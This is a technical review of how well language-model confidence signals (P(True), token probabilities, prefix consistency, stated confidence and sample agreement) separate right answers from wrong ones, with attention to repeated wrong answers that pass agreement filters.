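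P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, a word-completion task, programming, arithmetic and GSM8K. On average across the five tasks, the largest model gave higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, and larger models generally did this better than smaller ones. The main test included 20 worked examples in the prompt. Adding examples mostly improved calibration and helped less with ranking right answers above wrong ones.

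Self-evaluation improved when the prompt also included several of the model's other answers to the same question. If eight of nine other samples agree with the answer under review, P(True) can reflect that agreement as well as the model's assessment of the solution, so it is no longer evidence independent of a majority vote.

Kadavath and colleagues warned that models tend to find their own samples plausible, and some later results are much worse than theirs. In *The Riddle of Reflection*, a 2025 study of Indian riddles, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 39% of the riddles correctly. When it then judged its own answers with a yes or no, it approved all of the right ones and more than 95% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the approved answers would have raised precision from 39% to about 40%. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B identified flaws in another model's reasoning 44.1%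 of the time, but in its own only 17.3%.

These are riddles rather than mathematics, and a yes-or-no verdict contains less information than P(True). A model that judges all its answers correct might still give the right ones a probability of 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.95, so P(True) could still rank the right answers above the wrong ones.

A model's rating of an answer also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind it. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) has a model compare several solutions to competition problems and rate each from 1 to 10, with instructions to grade only the final answer and give no credit for rigor.

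### Comparing P(True) with cheaper scores

Asking a model to check its answer is only worthwhile if the check adds information to the probabilities already available. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared P(True) with total and average log-probability on two non-mathematical multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The models wrote no reasoning. Phalod scored each option, converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and took the most probable option as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence.

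| AUROC for Qwen-7B | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.555 | 0.593 |
| Total log-probability | 0.753 | 0.742 |
| P(True) | 0.886 | 0.667 |

If a filter kept the more confident half of the ARC-Challenge answers, 12.1% of the kept answers would be wrong when ranked by P(True) and 14.8% when ranked by the total. On TruthfulQA, the error rates would be 35.1% and 25.7%, so the extra check would make the filter worse. Phalod suggests, as one explanation, that a model may detect a weak inference but not a firmly held false belief.

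Results for other models were mixed. On TruthfulQA, P(True) for TinyLlama-1.1B had an AUROC of 0.363, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. For Qwen-1.5B, rewording the prompt changed the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B also did poorly, but it answered only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly without written reasoning, so this result is weak evidence of how well it can check a worked solution.

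The good results for total log-probability on multiple-choice tests don't carry over directly to mathematics either, because those tests compare a fixed list of short options, while two written solutions can differ in length by hundreds of tokens.

### Weighting votes by confidence

For mathematics, the weighted votes that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested provide better evidence on P(True). If cᵢ is the confidence score of sample i, that sample's vote has the weight

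exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

When T is very large, all votes count equally, as in a plain majority vote, and when it is close to 0, the most confident sample alone determines the answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T for each model and score using a tenth of the data. Without this adjustment, P(True) saved 32% of samples instead of 46%.

Across all nine models, P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones on the same question between 57.5% and 74.9% of the time on MATH, and between 61.9% and 81.4% on GSM8K. These rates did not improve steadily with model size on either benchmark. For example, the GSM8K rate was slightly lower for Qwen2.5-72B than for the 14B model.

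Of the four scores, the one with the best calibration helped the vote least. With ten samples per question, the stated yes-or-no judgment had a calibration error of 0.005 but saved only 10% of samples. Average token probability had the worst calibration error, 0.090, but saved 31%.

Much of the benefit came from close votes. With five samples, weighting by P(True) raised accuracy by 1.6% relative to a plain vote, and using P(True) only to break ties raised it by 1.3%. Using only the most confident sample's answer, without a vote, lowered accuracy by 1.9% with five samples and by 4.5% with ten. Drawing more samples gives a confident mistake more chances to appear, so P(True) works better for adjusting the vote than for replacing it.

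Confidence scores might also help choose between chains that reach the same answer, which agreement can't do. Two annotators looked for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses to questions from a test of general knowledge and reasoning, without seeing the model's confidence. They found such signs in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones, and incomplete calculations in 22% and 2% respectively. The annotators lacked specialist knowledge and were looking for visible flaws, so this is only weak evidence that the score can identify sound solutions.

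### Prefix consistency

Iwase and colleagues proposed testing a model's confidence by cutting its solution off after 75% of the tokens, having the model write a new ending, and checking whether it reached the same answer. This signal, which they call prefix consistency, doesn't require token probabilities or a judgment from the model.

Right answers came back more often than wrong ones for all five reasoning models on all four benchmarks. When GPT-OSS-120B solved problems from the February 2026 HMMT competition, for example, right answers came back 87.8% of the time and wrong ones 48.1%. With one new ending per solution, there are only two possible results, so the AUROC follows directly from these rates:

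AUROC = 1/2 + (r_C − r_W) / 2

Here r_C and r_W are the rates at which right and wrong answers recur. For this example, the formula gives 0.70. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC of the signals compared in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and its AUROC was typically around 0.7.

One of the benchmarks, FrontierScience-Olympiad, covers science. On the other three, which are mathematics competitions, prefix consistency came first in 11 of 15 combinations:

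| Signal | Mean AUROC in mathematics | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 0.70 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Self-certainty over the last tokens only | 0.59 | 0.36–0.76 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.44–0.72 |
| Self-certainty | 0.53 | 0.34–0.66 |

The ranges matter as much as the means. For Ministral3-14B, self-certainty was below 0.5 on every benchmark, so wrong solutions usually had higher scores than right ones. For Nemotron2-9B, P(True) beat prefix consistency on two of the three mathematics competitions. A researcher without an answer key could not directly tell which case applied to a new model.

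In a weighted vote, answers that return get more weight. This can rescue a right answer that would lose a plain vote. Suppose a question has only two possible answers. When the new ending changes the answer, each of the two gets one vote and they cancel out, so only solutions whose answer returns affect the outcome. The right answer wins in the long run if its share of the original samples is above

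r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With the HMMT rates above, that is about 35%, compared with 50% for a plain vote. Including the tokens used for the extra endings, the weighted vote typically came close to a plain vote's best accuracy with 4.6 times fewer tokens. It needed more tokens than a plain vote for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where single samples were already right 90% of the time.

### Why the AUROC figures are not comparable

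Prefix consistency's 0.70 is not directly comparable with the 0.836 that Zollo and colleagues reported for agreement, because the two figures measure different things. Iwase and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same question, calculated an AUROC for each question and averaged the results. Zollo and colleagues pooled answers to different questions, as Phalod did.

A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can have a high pooled AUROC and a within-question AUROC of 0.5, because very few of the pooled pairs of correct and incorrect answers come from the same question. For example, if a model answers 30 questions ten times each and gets nine samples right on each of 15 easy questions and one right on each of 15 hard ones, only 270 of the 22,500 pairs (about 1%) come from the same question.

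The within-question figure also leaves out every question where the samples are all right or all wrong, because there are no right and wrong samples to compare. The excluded questions include those where the model makes the same mistake every time, and a training filter based on agreement is most likely to let those mistakes through.

Even on the questions that count, a new ending to a solution often leads to the same wrong answer. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, wrong answers recurred 61.7% of the time. The first three quarters of a solution may already contain the mistake, and a new ending can then follow from it correctly. Iwase and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors may often be internally consistent miscalculations of this kind, but they haven't tested this explanation.

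## Stated confidence, and how the signals compare

Verbalized confidence is the easiest of the three signals to collect. The researcher asks the model in the prompt to write a number for its confidence after its answer. This takes only one sample, and it works even when the researcher can't see the model's token probabilities.

### Asking for a number

Del and colleagues used a typical prompt, instructing the model to solve the problem step by step and end with two lines in a fixed format, one for the answer and one for a confidence from 1 to 100. Unlike P(True), the number is ordinary generated text.

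They also compared three wordings. The plain one asks how confident the model is that its final answer is correct. Another asks the model to rate the reasoning, and explains that a score of 25, for example, means major gaps and an answer that is probably wrong. The third tells the model to treat its answer as fixed and rate its own doubt and hesitation. They tried each wording both in the original prompt and in a second run where the model reads a finished solution and rates it.

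In mathematics, the average AUROC of these six versions ranged from 0.676 to 0.738. The best version used a second run to check the reasoning, but the plain wording reached 0.732 without one. The three second-run versions differed by up to 0.06 even though they rated the same solutions, so the wording of the request matters.

### Confidence near the ceiling

Models often state nearly the same high confidence for every answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this in a pre-registered study. Seven models answered 524 TriviaQA questions and gave their confidence as a percentage.

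Cacioli predicted that models would, on average, state a confidence of 95% or higher for more than 60% of their answers. The actual average was 91.7%, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Two models never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers.

The study also applied a minimum standard for usable confidence scores. A model failed if, for example, more than 95% of its scores were on the same side of 50%. Cacioli predicted that at least four of the seven models would fail, and all seven did. Their AUROCs were between 0.527 and 0.683, so the scores contained some information, but it came from the few answers with confidence below the ceiling.

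Filtering by stated confidence helps little when a model gives most of its answers the same high number, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and it states 95% confidence for 98% of its right answers and 88% of its wrong ones. If all the other answers get the same lower number, the AUROC is 0.55. Keeping only the answers with 95% confidence retains 94% of them and raises precision from 60% to about 63%. A stricter threshold can't improve precision further because the retained answers all have the same stated confidence.

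Replacing percentages with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", made the results worse. The new prompt disrupted the answers themselves, and the accuracy of five models fell below 5%. The study therefore doesn't show whether categories would work better with a different prompt. It also used only small models and one short numeric prompt, and didn't test mathematics.

The problem seems to lie partly in how models turn internal information into a number. In a later experiment, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from the internal state of Gemma 3 4B whether its answer was right. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence. The paper also cites research that traced inflated confidence in wrong answers to specific parts of a model's network.

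### Why rewards don't spread the numbers out

Reasoning models show the same pattern in mathematics. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each problem in a large mathematics set from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was concentrated near the top of the scale for wrong answers as well as right ones.

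One way to correct this is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favors those with higher rewards. Rewarding only right answers gives the model no reason to report doubt, so some methods add a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer loses about 0.90 if the stated confidence is 0.95, and 0.09 if it is 0.30.

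When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. They explain this by the fact that a model learns only from the numbers it tries. In their simplified analysis, the strength of the push towards a particular confidence value is

π × (u − J)

where π is the probability of stating that value, u is its expected reward and J is the average over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.30 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.30 is then about 0.004. If the model stated both values equally often, it would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

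A model can reduce its average calibration error by slightly lowering its high stated confidence on every answer, without learning which answers are doubtful. After the training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Wang, Luo and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses per problem and set the target confidence for each response to

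½ × (share of the 50 that are right) + ½ × z

If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, each correct response gets a confidence target of 0.8 and each incorrect one gets 0.3. The training set had the same number of examples for each target value. The model learned the confidence numbers from all the responses, but learned the reasoning only from the correct ones. Averaged over eight mathematics tests, adding this training stage raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 and lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086.

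This method requires an answer key for both the targets and the rewards. Replacing the answer key with agreement would carry the same risk from repeated mistakes as BASC does.

Like agreement, stated confidence can be well calibrated on easy problems and still rank answers poorly. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time on GSM8K, with an ECE of only 0.034 but an AUROC of 0.679. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it was right 48% of the time, with a much worse ECE (0.425) but a better AUROC (0.819).

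### Training a model to state its own agreement

If a model could learn to state how often its samples agree, one response would provide information that otherwise takes ten. Cacioli tested a version of this idea with Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it should learn to state for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten.

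Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, but it counts right answers, which requires an answer key. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, agreement is 1.0 but the target here is 5%. The count's AUROC of 0.999 in the study mostly shows that a model that gets a question right ten times will probably get it right again. It is not evidence that agreement alone predicts correctness that well.

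The pre-registered version of the experiment failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli trained only on the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was right. Most of these were answered correctly ten times out of ten, so nearly every training example had a confidence target of 95%. The excluded questions contained almost all the examples of low confidence. After training, the model stated high confidence even more often than before, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

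Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. The model stated 5% confidence for about half of them, where it was right 22.3% of the time, and 95% for nearly all the rest, where it was right 77.1% of the time. A control model trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the targets to the questions. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, and the result comes from one model and one training run.

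A filter for self-training can cause the same problem. If it keeps only questions with high agreement, almost none of the remaining examples express doubt. A researcher who also wants to train the model's stated confidence needs some of the examples that the filter discarded.

Wang, Luo and colleagues compared several confidence targets in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on responses from a shared set of 5,400, half of them right, and tested it on the same eight mathematics tests:

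| Target for stated confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.719 | 0.332 |
| Share of ten responses with similar content | 0.577 | 0.394 |
| Average token probability | 0.747 | 0.242 |
| Share of ten responses that were right | 0.735 | 0.192 |
| Average of that share and the response's own correctness | 0.797 | 0.177 |

The training target closest to agreement did worse than no training. However, it compared whole responses rather than final answers, and the model trained on it saw only correct responses and trained for half as many steps, so the result is weak evidence about training on final-answer agreement. Token probability can be used as a target without an answer key, but the experimenters used a key to select the training examples.

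### Stated confidence against agreement

Del and colleagues compared stated confidence and agreement in three reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K (1,319 questions), AIME 2024 and 2025 (60) and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (1,351), a mostly multiple-choice test.

Each model answered every question ten times. Del and colleagues then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of the ten responses and took the most common answer. They calculated its agreement, the average confidence stated by the samples that gave it, and an equal mix of the two:

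mix = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence

The table shows the AUROC of each signal, averaged over the three models.

| Signal | All mathematics | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.787 | 0.687 | 0.664 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.849 | 0.775 | 0.817 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.661 | 0.633 | 0.826 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.776 | 0.707 | 0.900 |
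| Equal mix, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.895 |
| Equal mix, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.887 | 0.824 | 0.941 |

On average, combining the two signals over two samples beats using either one alone over eight. But the average gives the 60 AIME problems the same weight as each of the larger tests. On GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, the two-sample combination is only slightly better than stated confidence averaged over eight samples, so its main advantage there is needing a quarter of the samples.

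Leaving out AIME also widens the gap between the two separate signals. With eight samples, stated confidence then averages 0.812 and agreement 0.742, a gap of 0.07 compared with 0.02 in the overall figures.

Agreement did worst with Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, where going from two samples to eight raised its AUROC only from 0.570 to 0.597. With two samples, an AUROC of 0.570 means the samples agreed only 14 percentage points more often when the chosen answer was right than when it was wrong. If they agreed nearly every time the answer was right, they also agreed about 85% of the time when it was wrong.

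### The reversal on AIME

On AIME, agreement predicted correctness better than stated confidence at every number of samples, but the evidence is weak. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, missed only about one to three of the 60 problems, so its AUROC depends almost entirely on how those few mistakes were ranked. With a single stated confidence, its AUROC was 0.576 with a standard deviation of 0.211. This standard deviation reflects only the choice of samples, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

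The reversal also appeared in only two of the three models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreement scored 0.880 with eight samples, while stated confidence scored 0.706. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, stated confidence was better, at 0.952 against 0.897 for agreement.

Del and colleagues attribute the reversal to unusually weak stated confidence on AIME. The main comparison used the wording about doubt and hesitation, and they report that a simpler request did substantially better on AIME. This is probably only part of the explanation, because agreement also did much better on AIME than on the other two tests. With two samples, its AUROC was 0.826 on AIME, compared with 0.633 and 0.661 on the others.

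Agreement also did better than stated confidence outside mathematics, on 1,101 law questions. With eight samples, agreement scored 0.668 and stated confidence scored 0.594, and agreement was ahead for all three models. Which signal does better therefore depends on the task.

### Why the mix works

With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many right and wrong answers are tied. Stated confidence can break those ties. In this made-up example, two answers are right and two are wrong:

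| Answer | Agreement | Average stated confidence | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.985 |
| Right | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.950 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.900 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 |

The first wrong answer has the same agreement score as the two right ones, and stated confidence ranks the second wrong answer above one of the right ones, so each signal has an AUROC of 0.75. The mix of the two signals ranks both right answers above the wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1.

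Del and colleagues found almost the same AUROC over a wide range of weights for agreement and stated confidence, as long as both signals counted. With two samples, this is probably because agreement can take only two values. If the weights are equal, an answer on which the samples disagree can rank above one on which they agree only if its stated confidence is more than 0.5 higher, which is rare when most stated confidences are near the top of the scale. The combined score therefore usually ranks answers by agreement first, then by stated confidence within each group.

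Mixing stated confidence with self-consistency helps less as the number of samples grows. Del and colleagues found that the two signals' rankings became more alike with more samples and differed most in mathematics, where mixing also helped most. Going from one stated confidence to a two-sample mix raised AUROC by 0.129 in mathematics and by 0.064 in both the other sciences and the humanities.

Long reasoning may make agreement less informative when there are only a few samples. A reasoning model can try several approaches within one response and abandon those that fail, so two long responses can end in the same answer even when the model considered others along the way. If the responses were short, some of those other answers might have appeared as disagreement between samples.

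Del and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in gpt-oss-20b, using the same number of tokens for each. In mathematics, physics and psychology, agreement between samples was a markedly weaker signal of correctness at high effort, while stated confidence remained a strong one. High-effort responses are longer, so fewer samples fit in the same number of tokens, which may account for part of the difference. The experiment also used only one model.

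### What these values mean for a filter

Del and colleagues scored the most common answer to each question and compared answers across questions, as a training filter would.

The next table converts four of the mathematics averages into results for a filter whose threshold is set to keep 80% of the right answers. The conversion is based on the assumption that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

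| Signal | AUROC | Wrong answers kept | Precision if 90% of answers are right | Precision if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.713 | 52% | 93% | 61% |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 38% | 95% | 68% |
| Mix, 2 samples | 0.842 | 28% | 96% | 74% |
| Mix, 8 samples | 0.884 | 20% | 97% | 80% |

When a model already answers 90% of questions correctly, even the best signal adds only seven points of precision, and the filter discards a fifth of the right answers. When half of the answers are wrong, the choice of signal matters much more, but even with the best one, a fifth of the examples kept have wrong answers. Real scores don't form smooth bell curves. If a model states the same confidence for most answers, there may be no threshold that keeps exactly 80% of the right answers.

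An equal mix needs no answer key to calculate, but its AUROC varies between models. In mathematics, the two-sample mix ranged from 0.805 for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0.872 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. The study didn't fine-tune any of the three models on a weaker model's labels, so these figures don't show how well the signals work in models trained that way.

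## Wrong answers that the model repeats

An agreement filter is worst at catching self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives almost every time. These differ from scattered errors, where the samples contain many different answers and the most common one is wrong, and from narrowly lost votes, where the right answer is a close second.

Suppose a model answers the roommates problem ten times. The right answer is 25, and leaving out "twice" gives 15.

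| Kind of error | Answers in ten samples | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered error | 15 three times, 25 twice, 20 twice, and 10, 30 and 35 once each | 0.3 |
| Narrowly lost vote | 15 five times, 25 four times, 20 once | 0.5 |
| Self-consistent error | 15 ten times | 1.0 |

The vote returns 15 in all three cases. A threshold of 0.6 discards the scattered error and the narrowly lost vote, but even the strictest threshold keeps the self-consistent error.

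### A misreading that every sample shares

Suppose the model overlooks "twice" in 95% of its samples and then adds 10 and 5 correctly 98% of the time. It will then answer 15 in about 93% of samples. These samples can reach 15 in different ways. One might add the numbers directly, another might set up the equation J = B + 5, and another might check its result by subtracting 5 from 15. All of this work is correct for the misread question, so it isn't evidence that the model read the question correctly.

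Now take another question, which the model reads correctly 95% of the time and then solves 98% of the time. Its right answer also has a probability of 93%. For either question, the chance that ten samples all give this answer is 0.93¹⁰, or about 0.48. If the model reads 90% of such questions correctly, then

P(right | ten matching answers) = (0.9 × 0.48) / (0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.48) = 0.9

The 0.48 cancels out, so the ten matching answers don't help tell the two questions apart. The probabilities also cancel with 1,000 samples, because each question produces about 930 matching answers.

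*TRUER* (2026) describes a MATH problem that asks for the smallest integer x for which √(x−1)/(x−2) is defined. The square root requires x to be at least 1 and the denominator rules out x = 2, so the answer is 1. A common wrong answer is 3, perhaps because the model treats the denominator as ruling out everything up to 2. In another example, the right answer, 501, was not among the model's candidate answers, so no method of choosing between them could have found it.

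### Larger models and self-consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how common these errors are. They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

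This definition is strict. A wrong answer that the model gives with 90% probability has only a 21% chance of appearing in all 15 samples, so many errors that Tan and colleagues count as inconsistent would easily pass a filter requiring 6 matching answers out of 10.

One study tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, where the wrong answer varies between samples, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors. For example, if a larger model makes 100 inconsistent errors instead of 300 and still makes 100 self-consistent ones, the self-consistent share rises from 25% to 50%.

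Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Larger models may also vary their answers less at a fixed temperature, which would make some inconsistent errors self-consistent. The study did not include mathematics, so it's unclear whether the same trend holds there.

The table shows how well several signals separate each kind of error from right answers, measured by average AUROC over four models and two datasets.

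| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The scores in the first row collapse largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. The samples for such an error all agree, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and a right answer whose samples vary looks more doubtful. The other signals don't compare samples, so their lower scores are more informative. They suggest that the model's probabilities and self-assessment also reflect the same error. The classifier does best, but training it requires examples labeled right or wrong.

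### Harder problems have more false majorities

A false majority is a wrong answer that wins the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) counted these on MATH-500 (a sample of 500 MATH problems) and two sets of competition problems, AMC and AIME 2024, and reports that the share of questions with a false majority "rises sharply with difficulty". The main experiments used models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, which do poorly on AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, answered correctly 33% of the time on MATH-500 and 8% of the time on AIME.

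A larger share of false majorities doesn't necessarily mean more self-consistent errors. With 64 samples, a wrong answer can win with six votes if the other votes are scattered, and an agreement threshold would discard it. The risk to a training filter depends on how many false majorities have high agreement.

### An audit of agreement

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined this with 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students collected. The students ran three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1.0. The questions came from AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

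Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means the two have no tendency to rise together. Ding describes these correlations as positive but weak.

These values understate how well agreement orders the questions, because correctness has only two possible values and even a perfect ordering gives a correlation below 1. If a share p of the majority answers is right and no two questions have the same agreement, then

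rank correlation = √(12 × p × (1 − p)) × (AUROC − 0.5)

When half of the answers are right, a perfect ordering gives only 0.87. The AUROC figures in the next two tables come from this formula. The true values are slightly lower because some questions have the same agreement.

On GPQA, the results were poor:

| Model | Majority answer right | Agreement of 0.8 or more | Right among those | Rank correlation | Approximate AUROC |
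|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

GPT-4.1, which Ding treats as the frontier model, was the most consistent. On GPQA, an entry is one student's set of samples for a question. GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of its entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Keeping only the answers that meet this threshold would raise precision from 48% to just 52%. For GPT-4.1 mini, it would raise precision from 52% to 64%.

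Many of these errors recurred when different students wrote the prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question. Ding notes that some of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make the model look worse than it is.

On AIME, agreement was a much better guide:

| Model | Mean agreement | Majority answer right | Rank correlation | Approximate AUROC |
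|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 | 0.74 |

The highest correlation in the audit, 0.59, also came from GPT-4.1 mini on AIME. Confident errors there often had no wrong integer that recurred across students. On GPQA, every wrong answer is one of three options, so wrong answers match much more often.

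GPQA's multiple-choice format also creates agreement that has little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models avoided option D regardless of which answer it contained. Mathematics questions with free-form answers don't have this problem, so the GPQA figures probably exaggerate how often confident answers are wrong in mathematics.

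GPT-4.1 is no longer a frontier model, and it doesn't reason at length before answering. To see whether the pattern held outside OpenAI's models, Ding also ran a smaller check on three newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached an agreement of 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Sonnet 4.6, which was less consistent, 20% of such answers were wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that newer models still have the problem.

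### Whether a second model helps

A second model can expose a repeated error if it doesn't make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues report that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this difference to improve their classifier. They ran the first model's answer through a second model, trained another classifier to judge the answer from the second model's internal state, and took a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. For self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83. Even a smaller second model could help. On science answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier based on Llama3.2-3B was slightly worse than the original one (0.813 against 0.825), but the two together reached 0.845. This is encouraging when only a weaker model is available as a check, although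 both classifiers need true labels for training.

Ding found much more overlap between models from different companies. On 46 GPQA questions, Ding counted how often GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The figures for overlap expected by chance account for which wrong options each model tends to choose.

| Claude model | Both models wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
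|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 questions | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 questions | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 questions | 50% | 27% |

The result for Opus could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). On the shared errors, both models usually had high agreement among their own samples, so requiring each model to be confident would not have removed most of those errors.

GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave the same majority answer on 48–63% of the questions, or 22 to 29 of the 46. Between 6 and 10 of those matching answers were wrong, an error rate somewhere between 21% and 45%. GPT-4.1 alone was wrong about half the time, so a match between the models is useful evidence that an answer is correct, but it is far from conclusive.

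The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right, while Ding's percentages cover only questions that both models missed. Tan and colleagues also used open answers, whereas Ding used four options. Two unrelated mistakes on AIME would rarely produce the same integer, so agreement between models should be stronger evidence there that the answer is correct. But a shared misreading can still lead both models to the same wrong number, as dropping "twice" leads to 15. Ding reports shared errors only for GPQA, so the audit doesn't show how often this happens in mathematics.

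The choice of second model matters a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same mistakes more often if they come from the same developer, have the same architecture or are similar in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) paired samples from two models and looked at the pairs in which at least one sample was wrong. For four combinations of models on GPQA Diamond, both samples gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of those pairs. A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers may not be a reliable check on the weaker model, because it may have learned the same mistakes.

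### Restating the question

Changing the form of a question without changing its meaning can also expose a repeated error. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested this with charts. A program drew the same data in eight styles, varying features such as color, font and plotting software. The right answer was the same for every version, so a model that changed its answer had to be wrong at least once.

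Three models that accept images answered a question about each version and, for comparison, answered it eight times about a single version. The majority answer across different drawings was right 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points more often than the majority answer across repeated samples. Agreement across drawings also had an AUROC 0.10 higher on average than agreement across repeated samples.

The type of variation mattered more than the number of variations. Switching the plotting software raised disagreement by about 10 percentage points, changing the bar labels raised it by 4, and most other changes had no clear effect.

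Khanbayov and Kurban also work out when high agreement guarantees a right answer. If no single wrong answer has more than 1/L of the total probability of all wrong answers, then no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, and any answer that does must be right. If L is 2, for example, a probability above 50% is enough.

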